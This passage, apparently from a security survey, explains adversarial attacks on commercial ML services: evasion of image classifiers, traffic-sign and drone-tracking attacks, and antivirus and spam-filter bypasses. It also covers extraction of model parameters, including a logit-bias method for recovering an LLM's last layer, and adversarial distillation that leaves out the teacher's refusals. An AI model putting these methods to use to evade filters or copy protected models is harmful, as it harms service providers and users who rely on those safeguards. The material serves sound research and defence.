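The paper's figures on time and money are easier to apply to real services. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds for each one. Sent one after another, a thousand queries would take 8 to 33 minutes, and the million queries in the full experiment would take 6 to 23 days. At about $1 per 1,000 requests, an attacker who needs only one doctored picture would pay about $1, but the full experiment would cost $1,000 on a commercial service, which helps explain why researchers run their experiments on their own machines.

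Sending queries in parallel also makes the delay less of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues built a toolbox that can attack many pictures at once, without changing the method, or send many queries about one picture at once. The second approach only works if the queries don't depend on each other's answers. The noise method of Ilyas and colleagues suits it because all 50 queries in a gradient estimate can be sent together. Its median attack of 11,550 queries would take between 1.6 and 6.4 hours in sequence, but about two to eight minutes in batches of 50. The Square Attack gains less because it needs each answer to choose the next square.

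Other researchers did test commercial services, with methods that need few queries. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, using images prepared on a substitute model and two queries per image. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that adding random noise to a picture, rotating it or removing its colour fooled the Google, Microsoft and Clarifai services about 100% of the time, and Amazon's about 50%. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer these simple changes produce, and a person can easily see that a picture has been rotated, but they may be enough for someone who only wants to get a banned image past a filter. The percentages describe the services as they were in 2019 and 2020,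 and the providers may have replaced the models since.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Physical attacks face more obstacles because a printed pattern has to work through a camera, at changing distances and in changing light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, carried out with altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. Later tests on commercial cars also tended to involve a single model of car, so they left open whether the attacks would work on others.

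The best evidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars from top-selling brands. They chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world, and used each to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. They prepared each attack on two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each in three drives.

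Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. The published rates did not predict which attacks would succeed. The attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed in all ten of its combinations, while those with rates of 18.9% and 46.1% each worked once.

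Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a feature that academic tests had left out. Some cars' software stores a sign and its location until the car has passed it, so a hiding attack must work at every moment when the camera might recognise the sign. The researchers showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

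Suppose the camera gets ten independent chances to detect the sign during the approach, and the sticker defeats each one with 90% probability. The sign stays hidden throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the sticker works half the time, this drops to about one in a thousand. Earlier papers averaged success over video frames or distances, so they would have scored these stickers at 90% and 50%. When Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks to allow for the car's memory, some with rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

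Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that failed did store them. The unknown models in the cars probably also differed too much from the two public detectors for the attacks to transfer. Attacks transfer better when the attacker can find a model similar to the target. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, describe an earlier study in which over 87% of Android apps using TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, were structurally similar to one another. The study's attack succeeded on all ten apps chosen to represent them.

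The low figure for cars also depends on how the test was run. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. This gave the camera about 22 seconds to recognise the sign, compared with four or five at 25 mph, so a hiding attack had to work for much longer than it would on a street. They also tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Making a false sign appear should be easier, since the car needs to detect it only once. If a fake sign had ten independent chances of being detected, each at 50%, it would succeed 99.9% of the time.

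### Drones that follow people

An attack on consumer drones did better. Many drones can follow a person automatically. The software draws a box around the person in the video, and the drone flies to keep the box at a constant size. If something shrinks the box to half its height, the drone halves its distance. In *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a pattern printed on an umbrella makes the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The drone then flies towards the person holding the umbrella.

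The researchers optimised their patterns on open tracking models and then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones whose software they could not see. Each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, on six flights and within 6 m on three; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Crashed on six flights |
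| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Crashed on eight flights |

The two drones that crashed are very light and follow at close range by default, so the umbrella only had to draw them in a short way. Xie and colleagues suspect that these models also lack checks on the tracker's state that the more advanced DJI drone has. In the white-box tests, the best patterns had brought the drone to within half a metre every time, but a researcher was carrying the drone towards the umbrella by hand to imitate its flight.

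Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why it transferred. In a digital test on the model the pattern was made for, an umbrella printed with an ordinary photograph of the tracked person scored slightly higher than the pattern did (46.3% against 42.0%, on a measure of how far the tracking box shrinks). So it isn't clear how much of the pattern's success on commercial drones came from optimisation and how much from its resemblance to a person. But when both the person and the place changed, the photograph's score on the same model fell to 6.8%, while a more elaborate optimised pattern still scored 34.1%.

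Much of the newer work on vehicles has not been tested on commercial products. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a way to use another vehicle to steer a self-driving car off its route, but its physical test used a Donkey Car, a small hobby platform. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that a printed camouflage on a 1:18-scale model car fooled three families of detector 66% to 73% of the time. The attack in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) starts from a simulator and full access to one model. Its black-box version still assumes that the target combines its camera images into a bird's-eye view in a similar way. These experiments can show that a pattern survives printing and changes of angle. Given the results of Wang and colleagues, however,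 success on a model car is weak evidence that an attack would work on a commercial one.

### Two security products in 2019

Researchers fooled two commercial security products in 2019. The first was Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus program that uses a neural network to decide whether a file is malicious. Two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian firm, studied how the program turned a file into numbers. They found that it relied heavily on text strings inside the file and strongly favoured those associated with one video game. Adding selected strings to the end of a malicious file made the program accept it, and the malware still worked. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* gives their success rate as 100% for the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger set of 384.

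In Cylance's own tests, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. The CERT Coordination Center noted in its official warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), that the attack would take little effort at either rate, since an unsophisticated attacker could use the same strings on any file. Three days after learning of the problem, Cylance sent out a fix that removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The center expected the fix to stop those particular strings but doubted that it would stop every similar trick, because the underlying weakness is common to machine-learning classifiers. It advised customers to keep other kinds of detection running alongside the product.

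The second case, an attack on Proofpoint's email filter, used a version of the substitute-model method. The filter wrote its spam scores into messages' hidden headers, and some of those headers reached outsiders when a mail server bounced a message back. Researchers at Silent Break Security used the scores to train a copy of the scoring model, then studied the copy to learn how to write emails that would score well.

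Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), named after the flaw's entry in a public register, accepts that all versions of the email product were affected but disputes the danger. The copied model produced only an intermediate spam score and played no part in detecting viruses. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a second engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient. The company rated the severity 3.7 out of 10 and told customers how to prevent the bounced messages and, if they wished, remove the scores from the headers. This is the vendor's own assessment, but its main point, that beating one model does not necessarily get an email past the whole filter, applies widely.

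Neither the Proofpoint attack nor the Cylance bypass was a crime. PromptRiskDB, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, labels both as exercises, the first in its entry *ProofPoint Evasion*. But it labels the evasion of a commercial phishing-page detector an "incident", carried out by unknown people.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

That phishing detector is central to the best-known argument that researchers have been studying the wrong attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), from universities and industry, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems for gain use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore seen little reason to defend against sophisticated ones. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no cases involving adversarial examples or gradients.

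Their other evidence is the phishing study described earlier. In July 2022, the detector left about 9,000 uncertain samples for human experts, and the great majority were unlike anything in the training data. Some of the rest used cropping and blurring, which are decades-old tricks. Google's detector had a similar weakness. Miao et al. (2023) found that an evasion technique published against an older version still got past one of the two classifiers in the new version, although a phishing page has to get past both.

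Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or even that a model was involved. The attack methods in the research literature need a clear answer to each query, which the spammer doesn't get.

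In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal may prefer to send a few hundred extra queries than to spend days working to avoid them. Yet of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted people's time.

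*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. Intrusion detectors don't answer queries from outsiders, and an intruder can more easily make simple changes to the traffic without feedback from the detector.

A successful adversarial example may go unnoticed, because the system records it as an ordinary harmless file or web page and no one has a reason to look at it again. The phishing study could have missed such attacks because it examined pages on which the detector's output was uncertain. An attacker with a good copy of the detector could keep changing a page until the copy rated it clearly safe, and if the change also fooled the real detector, the page would never reach human review. Someone who practises on a purchased product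 at home leaves even less evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling proof that such attacks don't happen a "probatio diabolica", a demand for evidence that nobody could supply. They ask for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after the fact.

Whether an attacker uses gradients is also a narrow test of sophistication. The Square Attack doesn't use them, and neither did the researchers who beat Cylance by studying how it worked. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the argument similarly, noting that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. Such a search can be deliberate, automated and aimed at one particular model.

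The evidence that criminals use simple tricks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they use nothing else. Even without incident records, there is reason to expect simple tricks, because an attacker gains little by running an optimisation while a blurred logo still gets past the detector. As detectors learn to catch blurred logos, attackers have more reason to try the next easiest method, which may well be an automated search if anyone can buy the product and test it at home.

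## How much of a model can be copied through its prediction interface?

The substitute models that attackers train for evasion are rough copies. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that Papernot and colleagues aimed for a substitute that agreed with its target on only about 80% of inputs, because that was enough for adversarial examples to transfer. An attacker who wants the model itself needs a better copy. Attackers can copy simple models exactly for a few cents, and small neural networks almost exactly after billions of queries. The best published attack on a large language model recovers one layer.

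### What counts as a copy

A competitor who wants to sell a cheaper image-moderation service needs a copy with high accuracy, meaning one that does the job about as well as the original. Someone who wants to get banned pictures past the original needs a copy with high fidelity, meaning one that gives the same answers, including the wrong ones. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) takes both terms from a 2020 paper by Jagielski and colleagues, and defines fidelity strictly, as matching outputs on every valid input. Most experiments measure fidelity as the share of test inputs on which the two models agree.

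Suppose the original model and its copy each sort 90 of 100 test pictures correctly into "allowed" and "banned". They agree on all 100 if they get the same ten wrong, but on only 80 if their errors don't overlap. Both copies would serve the competitor equally well, but only the first shows which banned pictures the original lets through.

A third aim is to recover the parameters, which also gives the attacker fidelity and makes every white-box attack possible. The attacker can't expect to get the provider's exact weights, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. Researchers therefore count a recovery as exact if it differs from the original only in ways that leave the function unchanged.

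### Three answers for three unknowns

Tramèr and colleagues started with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds everything up and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker can undo the last step, since z = ln(p / (1 − p)). That leaves a plain linear model, which takes one query per unknown to solve, as before. Take a model whose hidden weights are 2 and −1 and whose intercept b is 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

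| Query | Exact probability | z | Rounded probability | z from the rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

The first answer is the intercept, 0.5. Subtracting it from the second and third answers gives 2 and −1, the only other parameters needed to copy the model.

If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the same subtractions give 1.953, −0.979 and an intercept of 0.490. These parameters are off by about 2%, but they have all shrunk by nearly the same proportion, so the decision boundary hardly moves. The original switches class along the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5 and the copy along x₂ = 1.994x₁ + 0.5, so the two models assign almost all the same labels.

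Rounding causes larger errors where the model is confident. At (3, 0) the true probability is 0.9985, which the service reports as 1.00, and the formula then gives infinity. The attacker can avoid such inputs or recover the missing digits with more queries. If a small change to the input makes the reported value jump from 0.62 to 0.63, the true probability at the jump is 0.625. The attacker can locate the jump by bisection, to whatever input precision the service accepts.

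The attack was just as simple on real data. Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on public two-class data sets and copied them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities matched the originals' to within a billionth. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so copying a model may take very few queries even if training it was expensive. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to a similar attack on models with more than two classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used labels alone.

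They also tested two commercial platforms, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Amazon's service returned probabilities to 16 significant digits and charged $0.0001 per prediction. Copying a classifier for handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Copying a model trained on census records took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, partly because the attackers first had to work out how Amazon converted the customer's data into the model's inputs. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

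BigML, the other platform, sold access to decision trees, which have no such formula to solve. Each path through a tree's tests ends in a "leaf", which has a label and a confidence value. The attacker uses this pair to identify the leaf, changes one input at a time, and uses bisection to find the threshold where the pair changes. A credit-risk tree with 26 leaves, only two of which had the same pair, took 1,150 queries. A tree built from a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 different pairs. The attack still produced a copy that agreed with it on every input tested, using 4,013 queries, because BigML also answered queries with some inputs left blank. Rounding the confidence values is a better defence here than for logistic regression, because it gives more leaves the same pair. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees tested.

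### What it costs to see only labels

If the service returns only "yes" or "no", the three queries in the example give yes, yes and no, and countless lines would fit those answers. The attacker has to search for the boundary to find the right one. Bisection between (−1, 0) and (0, 0) locates it at x₁ = −0.25, and bisection between (0, 0) and (0, 1) locates it at x₂ = 0.5. These two points determine the line where the model changes its answer. With ten queries per search and three to check the end points, this takes 23 queries instead of three.

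An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries because a yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit, while a probability with 16 digits holds about 50. Labels also never reveal the overall scale of the weights. A model with weights 20 and −10 and intercept 5 gives the same labels as one with weights 2 and −1 and intercept 0.5, but with more confidence.

For two-class linear models, the label-only method that Tramèr and colleagues tested needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as an attack that used probabilities. A less exact method trained a rough copy, queried the inputs the copy was least certain about, and trained again. That copy reached 99% agreement with the original after 827 queries. For models with more than two classes, hiding the probabilities raised the average from 260 queries to 26,000, which would still have cost only $2.60 at Amazon's price.

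### Copying a neural network by training

Neural networks have many more unknowns, and their equations have no direct solution. Tramèr and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. For the largest, which had 2,225 parameters, they collected 11,125 answers and adjusted a copy's weights step by step until its probabilities fit those answers. The copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. When the interface returned only labels, copies made with an average of 108,200 queries per network agreed with the originals on 98% to 99% of inputs.

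This method, like training a substitute for evasion, works for networks of any size and needs no knowledge of the victim's architecture. It can produce a very accurate copy, but high fidelity is harder to achieve. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so even two runs on the same data produce networks that give different outputs for some inputs. The victim's answers determine how the copy should behave on the queried inputs and similar ones. On other inputs, the copy's behavior depends partly on chance. More queries reduce the differences between the copy and the victim but do not eliminate them.

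To do better, an attacker has to recover the weights. As Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recount, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who could see a small network's gradients could copy it almost bit for bit. Jagielski and colleagues then observed that an attacker can estimate those gradients from the outputs by finite differences, as ZOO does for evasion.

### Finding where a unit switches on

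These attacks exploit a common type of network built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero:

output = max(0, w·x + b)

As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves. When a unit switches, the rate jumps by an amount that depends on that unit's weights.

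Suppose one unit has the weights 2 and −1 and the intercept 0.5, the next layer multiplies its output by 3, and the rest of the network raises the final output by 1 for each increase of 1 in either input. The attacker holds x₂ at zero and slowly raises x₁. Up to x₁ = −0.25 the unit is off, and the slopes of the final output in x₁ and x₂ are (1, 1). Beyond that point they are (7, −2). The difference is (6, −3), which is the unit's weights times 3. The weighted sum plus the intercept is zero at the switching point, so the recovered intercept must be 1.5, because 6 × (−0.25) + 1.5 = 0. The recovered weights and intercept are three times the originals, but a copy that uses them gives the same output if its next layer multiplies by 1 instead of 3.

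The attacker does have to find the right sign for each unit before moving to the next layer. A unit with weights −6 and 3 and intercept −1.5 would switch at the same place and cause the same jump as the real unit, but it would be on where the real unit is off. A wrong sign would make the first layer's calculated outputs wrong, and the attacker needs to calculate those outputs for any input to recover the second layer in the same way as the first.

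Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov built their 2020 attack on these switching points. They could find the weights with a manageable number of queries, but they had to guess the signs, and the number of combinations doubles with every unit in a layer. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the later attacks in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each unit. Foerster and colleagues combined the two methods into a complete attack the same year, and Liu and colleagues extended it to deeper layers in 2026. All of these attacks need the network's raw scores.

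### Doing it from labels

With only labels, the attacker can't measure slopes but can still trace the decision boundary. In a ReLU network the boundary is made of flat pieces and can bend where a unit switches on or off. The direction perpendicular to the boundary changes at the bend because of that unit's weights. Labels reveal this direction on each side but not how steep the slope is, so one bend shows only that the weights are some combination of the two directions. For a unit in the first layer, a second bend from the same unit usually determines which combination.

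The attacker also has to work out which bends belong to the same unit. Chen, Tang and colleagues sorted 2,000 bends in about a minute, and they estimate that the earlier method would have taken 847 hours.

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first label-only attack in 2024, which needed exponential time to find the signs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time in 2025, but they tested it on trained networks only with access to the internal values. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete attack on trained networks with several inner layers using only labels.

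Their method for finding signs needs no further queries. On the side of a bend where a unit is on, its weights form part of the direction across the boundary, so that direction tends to line up more closely with the weights, or with their opposite, than it does on the other side. A single bend is weak evidence, but about 50 are usually enough. In a test on a network with five inner layers of 128 units, where the attacker already had exact values for everything except the signs, the method got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the previous method given the same bends.

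The complete attacks have worked only on much smaller networks:

| Network | What the attacker recovered from labels | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, four inner layers of 16 units (Ito and colleagues) | Every unit except those that almost never switch on | 5.3 billion |
| 784 inputs, six inner layers of 16 units (Ito and colleagues) | The same | 106 billion |
| 64 inputs, four inner layers of 64 units (Chen, Tang and colleagues) | Two layers and 26 units of the third, without signs | Up to 4.9 billion for a layer |
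| LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s (Chen, Tang and colleagues) | Both convolutional layers, about 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion |

Ito and colleagues' copies gave the same label as the original networks on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The networks were trained to classify pictures of digits and clothes, so these figures don't directly measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures.

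The larger of these two networks has about 14,000 parameters. The 106 billion queries would cost $10.6 million at Amazon's old price, and would take more than a century at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service allowed in 2019. Anyone with a laptop and some labelled digits could train an equally good network in minutes. Nearly all the queries were used to collect 400,000 bends, because the attacker has to search separately along each of the 784 inputs, on both sides of every bend, to measure the boundary's direction.

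The attack also assumes that the service accepts any real numbers as input and calculates with high precision, whereas an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per colour. The network must consist entirely of fully connected ReLU layers, and the attacker must know how many there are and how wide each one is. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the need to know the number and width of the layers for convolutional networks, the kind used for most image recognition. Someone who holds the device running the model may be able to avoid all these requirements by recovering the weights from physical traces such as power use.

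*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers as the complete attack, shows an exception to the claim of polynomial time. A unit that is always on never causes a bend, and one such unit can stop the recovery. If the unit switches only rarely, catching a switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The researchers instead work out the unit's weights from bends caused by the next layer.

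Defences against this kind of attack are new. Kurian and Aysu proposed the first, called Train to Defend, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on it.

### Why a language model's scores reveal its width

Language models are too large and too different for these methods, but their last layer has a weakness of its own. Before choosing the next word fragment, or token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, g₁ to g_h. The last layer turns this list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Written out, the scores are

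z = g₁·W₁ + g₂·W₂ + … + g_h·W_h

where each W is a fixed column of weights with one entry per token. The g values change with the prompt, but the columns stay the same. The number h is the model's width, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. The open model LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so each list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns.

For example, if a model with four tokens and a width of 2 has an output matrix with columns (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), its four scores are g₁, g₂, 2g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂. The third score equals twice the first plus the second for every prompt. Someone who saw enough answers would notice that the four scores vary in at most two independent ways.

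For a real model, the attacker sends many random prompts and collects the lists of scores in a table. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits the table into independent patterns and gives each one a strength. In exact arithmetic, at most h patterns can have a strength above zero. Rounding adds faint extra ones, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in strength. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found the drop almost exactly at the 2,048th pattern, once they had slightly more than 2,048 lists. On six open models, the attack's estimate of the width was off by at most one, except for the smallest version of GPT-2, where it found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

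The patterns also reveal the last layer, but with its columns mixed together. In the small example, the attacker might find (1, 1, 3, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 2), the sum and difference of the true columns, which can produce the same set of scores. More queries would not recover the true columns, because a model with mixed columns and correspondingly adjusted g values gives identical answers.

### What it recovered from OpenAI's models

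No commercial service returned the whole list of scores. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and a log-probability is the score minus a constant that is the same for every token in that answer. But customers could also add a bias to the score of any token they chose, a feature meant for steering the output. The attacker used it in four steps:

1. Send a prompt and note the likeliest token, which serves as a reference.
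2. Send the prompt again with a large bias on four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the reference.
3. Subtract the reference's log-probability from each of the four, so that the constant cancels, and then subtract the bias.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens.

Recovering the scores for every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the model's width, h, takes fewer, because slightly more than h scores from each prompt are enough.

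| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment beforehand and confirmed that the widths were right. It asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and the team did not extract those models' last layers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000. They suggest that customers could check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model, because the set of scores a model can produce works as a signature.

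OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned them. In early March 2024, customers on OpenAI's forum noticed that a logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned, as one reports in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. This change blocks the second step of the attack, but it also broke some customers' legitimate software.

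The attack is still possible after the change, but it takes more queries. As long as a bias affects the output, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model just begins to choose it, and the bias needed shows how far that token's score was below the top one. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query before the change. To prevent the attack, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggest replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens. A provider could also add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful to customers, or try to detect the queries, though attackers have often evaded detectors of this kind.

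Services that still return log-probabilities leak small details about their models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model uses for its scores from a single request. They looked for a constant that, when added back to all 20 log-probabilities, made each one a number the format can represent. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format, while older OpenAI models and Gemini 2.0 used a 32-bit format.

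### How far this is from a whole large model

The last layer holds a small share of a language model's weights, about 262 million of 65 billion (0.4%) in LLaMA 65B. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in this layer being copied and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath. The attacks on ReLU networks don't recover the remaining layers either. They need inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts, whereas a language model takes whole tokens. Language models also use units other than ReLUs, return answers of limited precision, and contain attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Cryptographers have begun to work on some of these obstacles. In 2026 Asselineau and colleagues published an attack on networks with other kinds of unit, and Wang, Lei and colleagues have studied attention.

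The number of queries needed does not in principle rule out a complete copy. A reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold up to about 5,000 bits. At eight bits per weight, LLaMA 65B comes to 520 billion bits, so an attacker would need at least 100 million replies, which is difficult but not impossible for a large, well-funded group to collect. Known methods need far more queries than this kind of minimum. By the same calculation, copying the 14,000-parameter network that Ito and colleagues copied required at least 34,000 labels, and they used 106 billion.

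Exact recovery is therefore a real threat to logistic regressions and decision trees, which many companies still use for credit and fraud decisions, but it does not currently threaten the weights of a large language model. Better methods could change that, and some steps of the ReLU attacks have become thousands of times faster within two years. For now, a competitor who wants to reproduce a chatbot's abilities can more easily collect its answers and train another model on them.

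## How are commercial language models copied at scale?

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under a licence that permits it. Adversarial distillation uses the same technique without permission. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of doing this on a very large scale, mostly through accounts opened under false names.

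### Why answers make good training data

Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces distillation to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classifier could learn from the labels a larger one produced. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face used distillation to make DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than Google's language model BERT and kept 97% of its performance. OpenAI was still publishing instructions for distilling its models through its own interface in October 2024.

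CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains in a paper on adversarial distillation that developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer refines it with worked examples and feedback. Distillation can supply material for both phases, but the 2026 campaigns mainly targeted post-training skills such as coding, tool use and reasoning.

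The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The student processes a prompt and the teacher's reply one token at a time, and at each position the training software computes a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.22. Training reduces the total loss over all the replies. This method needs only the teacher's text, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent distillation, although it blocks some of the attacks on a model's last layer.

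Written-out reasoning teaches a student model more than answers alone. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", a reply of "408" teaches the student little more than to produce 408 after that question. A reply that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then adds them gives the student small steps that it can nearly do already and can reuse on other problems. In a long programming task, the reasoning also records approaches the teacher tried and dropped, which the finished code omits.

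For this reason, the leading American companies no longer show customers the full reasoning. They return a summary, or an encrypted block that the customer's software stores and sends back with the next request. This reduces what a distiller can collect but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a summary, and a student model learned much more mathematics from the reconstructions than from the answers and summaries.

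A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that score well. The developer therefore needs a cheap source of reliable scores. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek got these scores by having Claude, Anthropic's model, mark answers against a list of criteria.

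### What the copy inherits

Like other copies made by training, a student matches its teacher best on the kinds of task that the distiller collected, but some skills carry over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own experiments produced distilled models that could help with dangerous biology or hacking, even though the training exchanges contained little about either. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes the same risk for cybersecurity, since a student that learns to find and repair software flaws also learns much of how to exploit them.

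Distillation mostly doesn't copy the teacher's safeguards. Some of them are separate programs that check requests and replies on the provider's servers, and training on the model's text can't reproduce those. The student can learn the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests only if the distiller keeps them in the training data, and someone collecting useful answers has good reason to discard them. The student's safety therefore depends on its own developer, who can add new safeguards, rather than on the teacher's.

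Training a student model on another model's outputs can also make it worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* examines cases where supervised fine-tuning had this effect. In one experiment, the student trained on an even mix of two kinds of example, marked A and B. It then did worse on prompts marked B but not on prompts marked A. The student had apparently learned bad habits for one context while keeping its general ability to reason, which suggests that mixing the data carefully can avoid some of the harm when distilling a model.

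### The disclosures of 2026

The year's first accusations came in February. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini, and that OpenAI wrote to Congress accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods.

Anthropic's disclosure on 23 February was much larger. It described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account, and Anthropic divided them among three companies:

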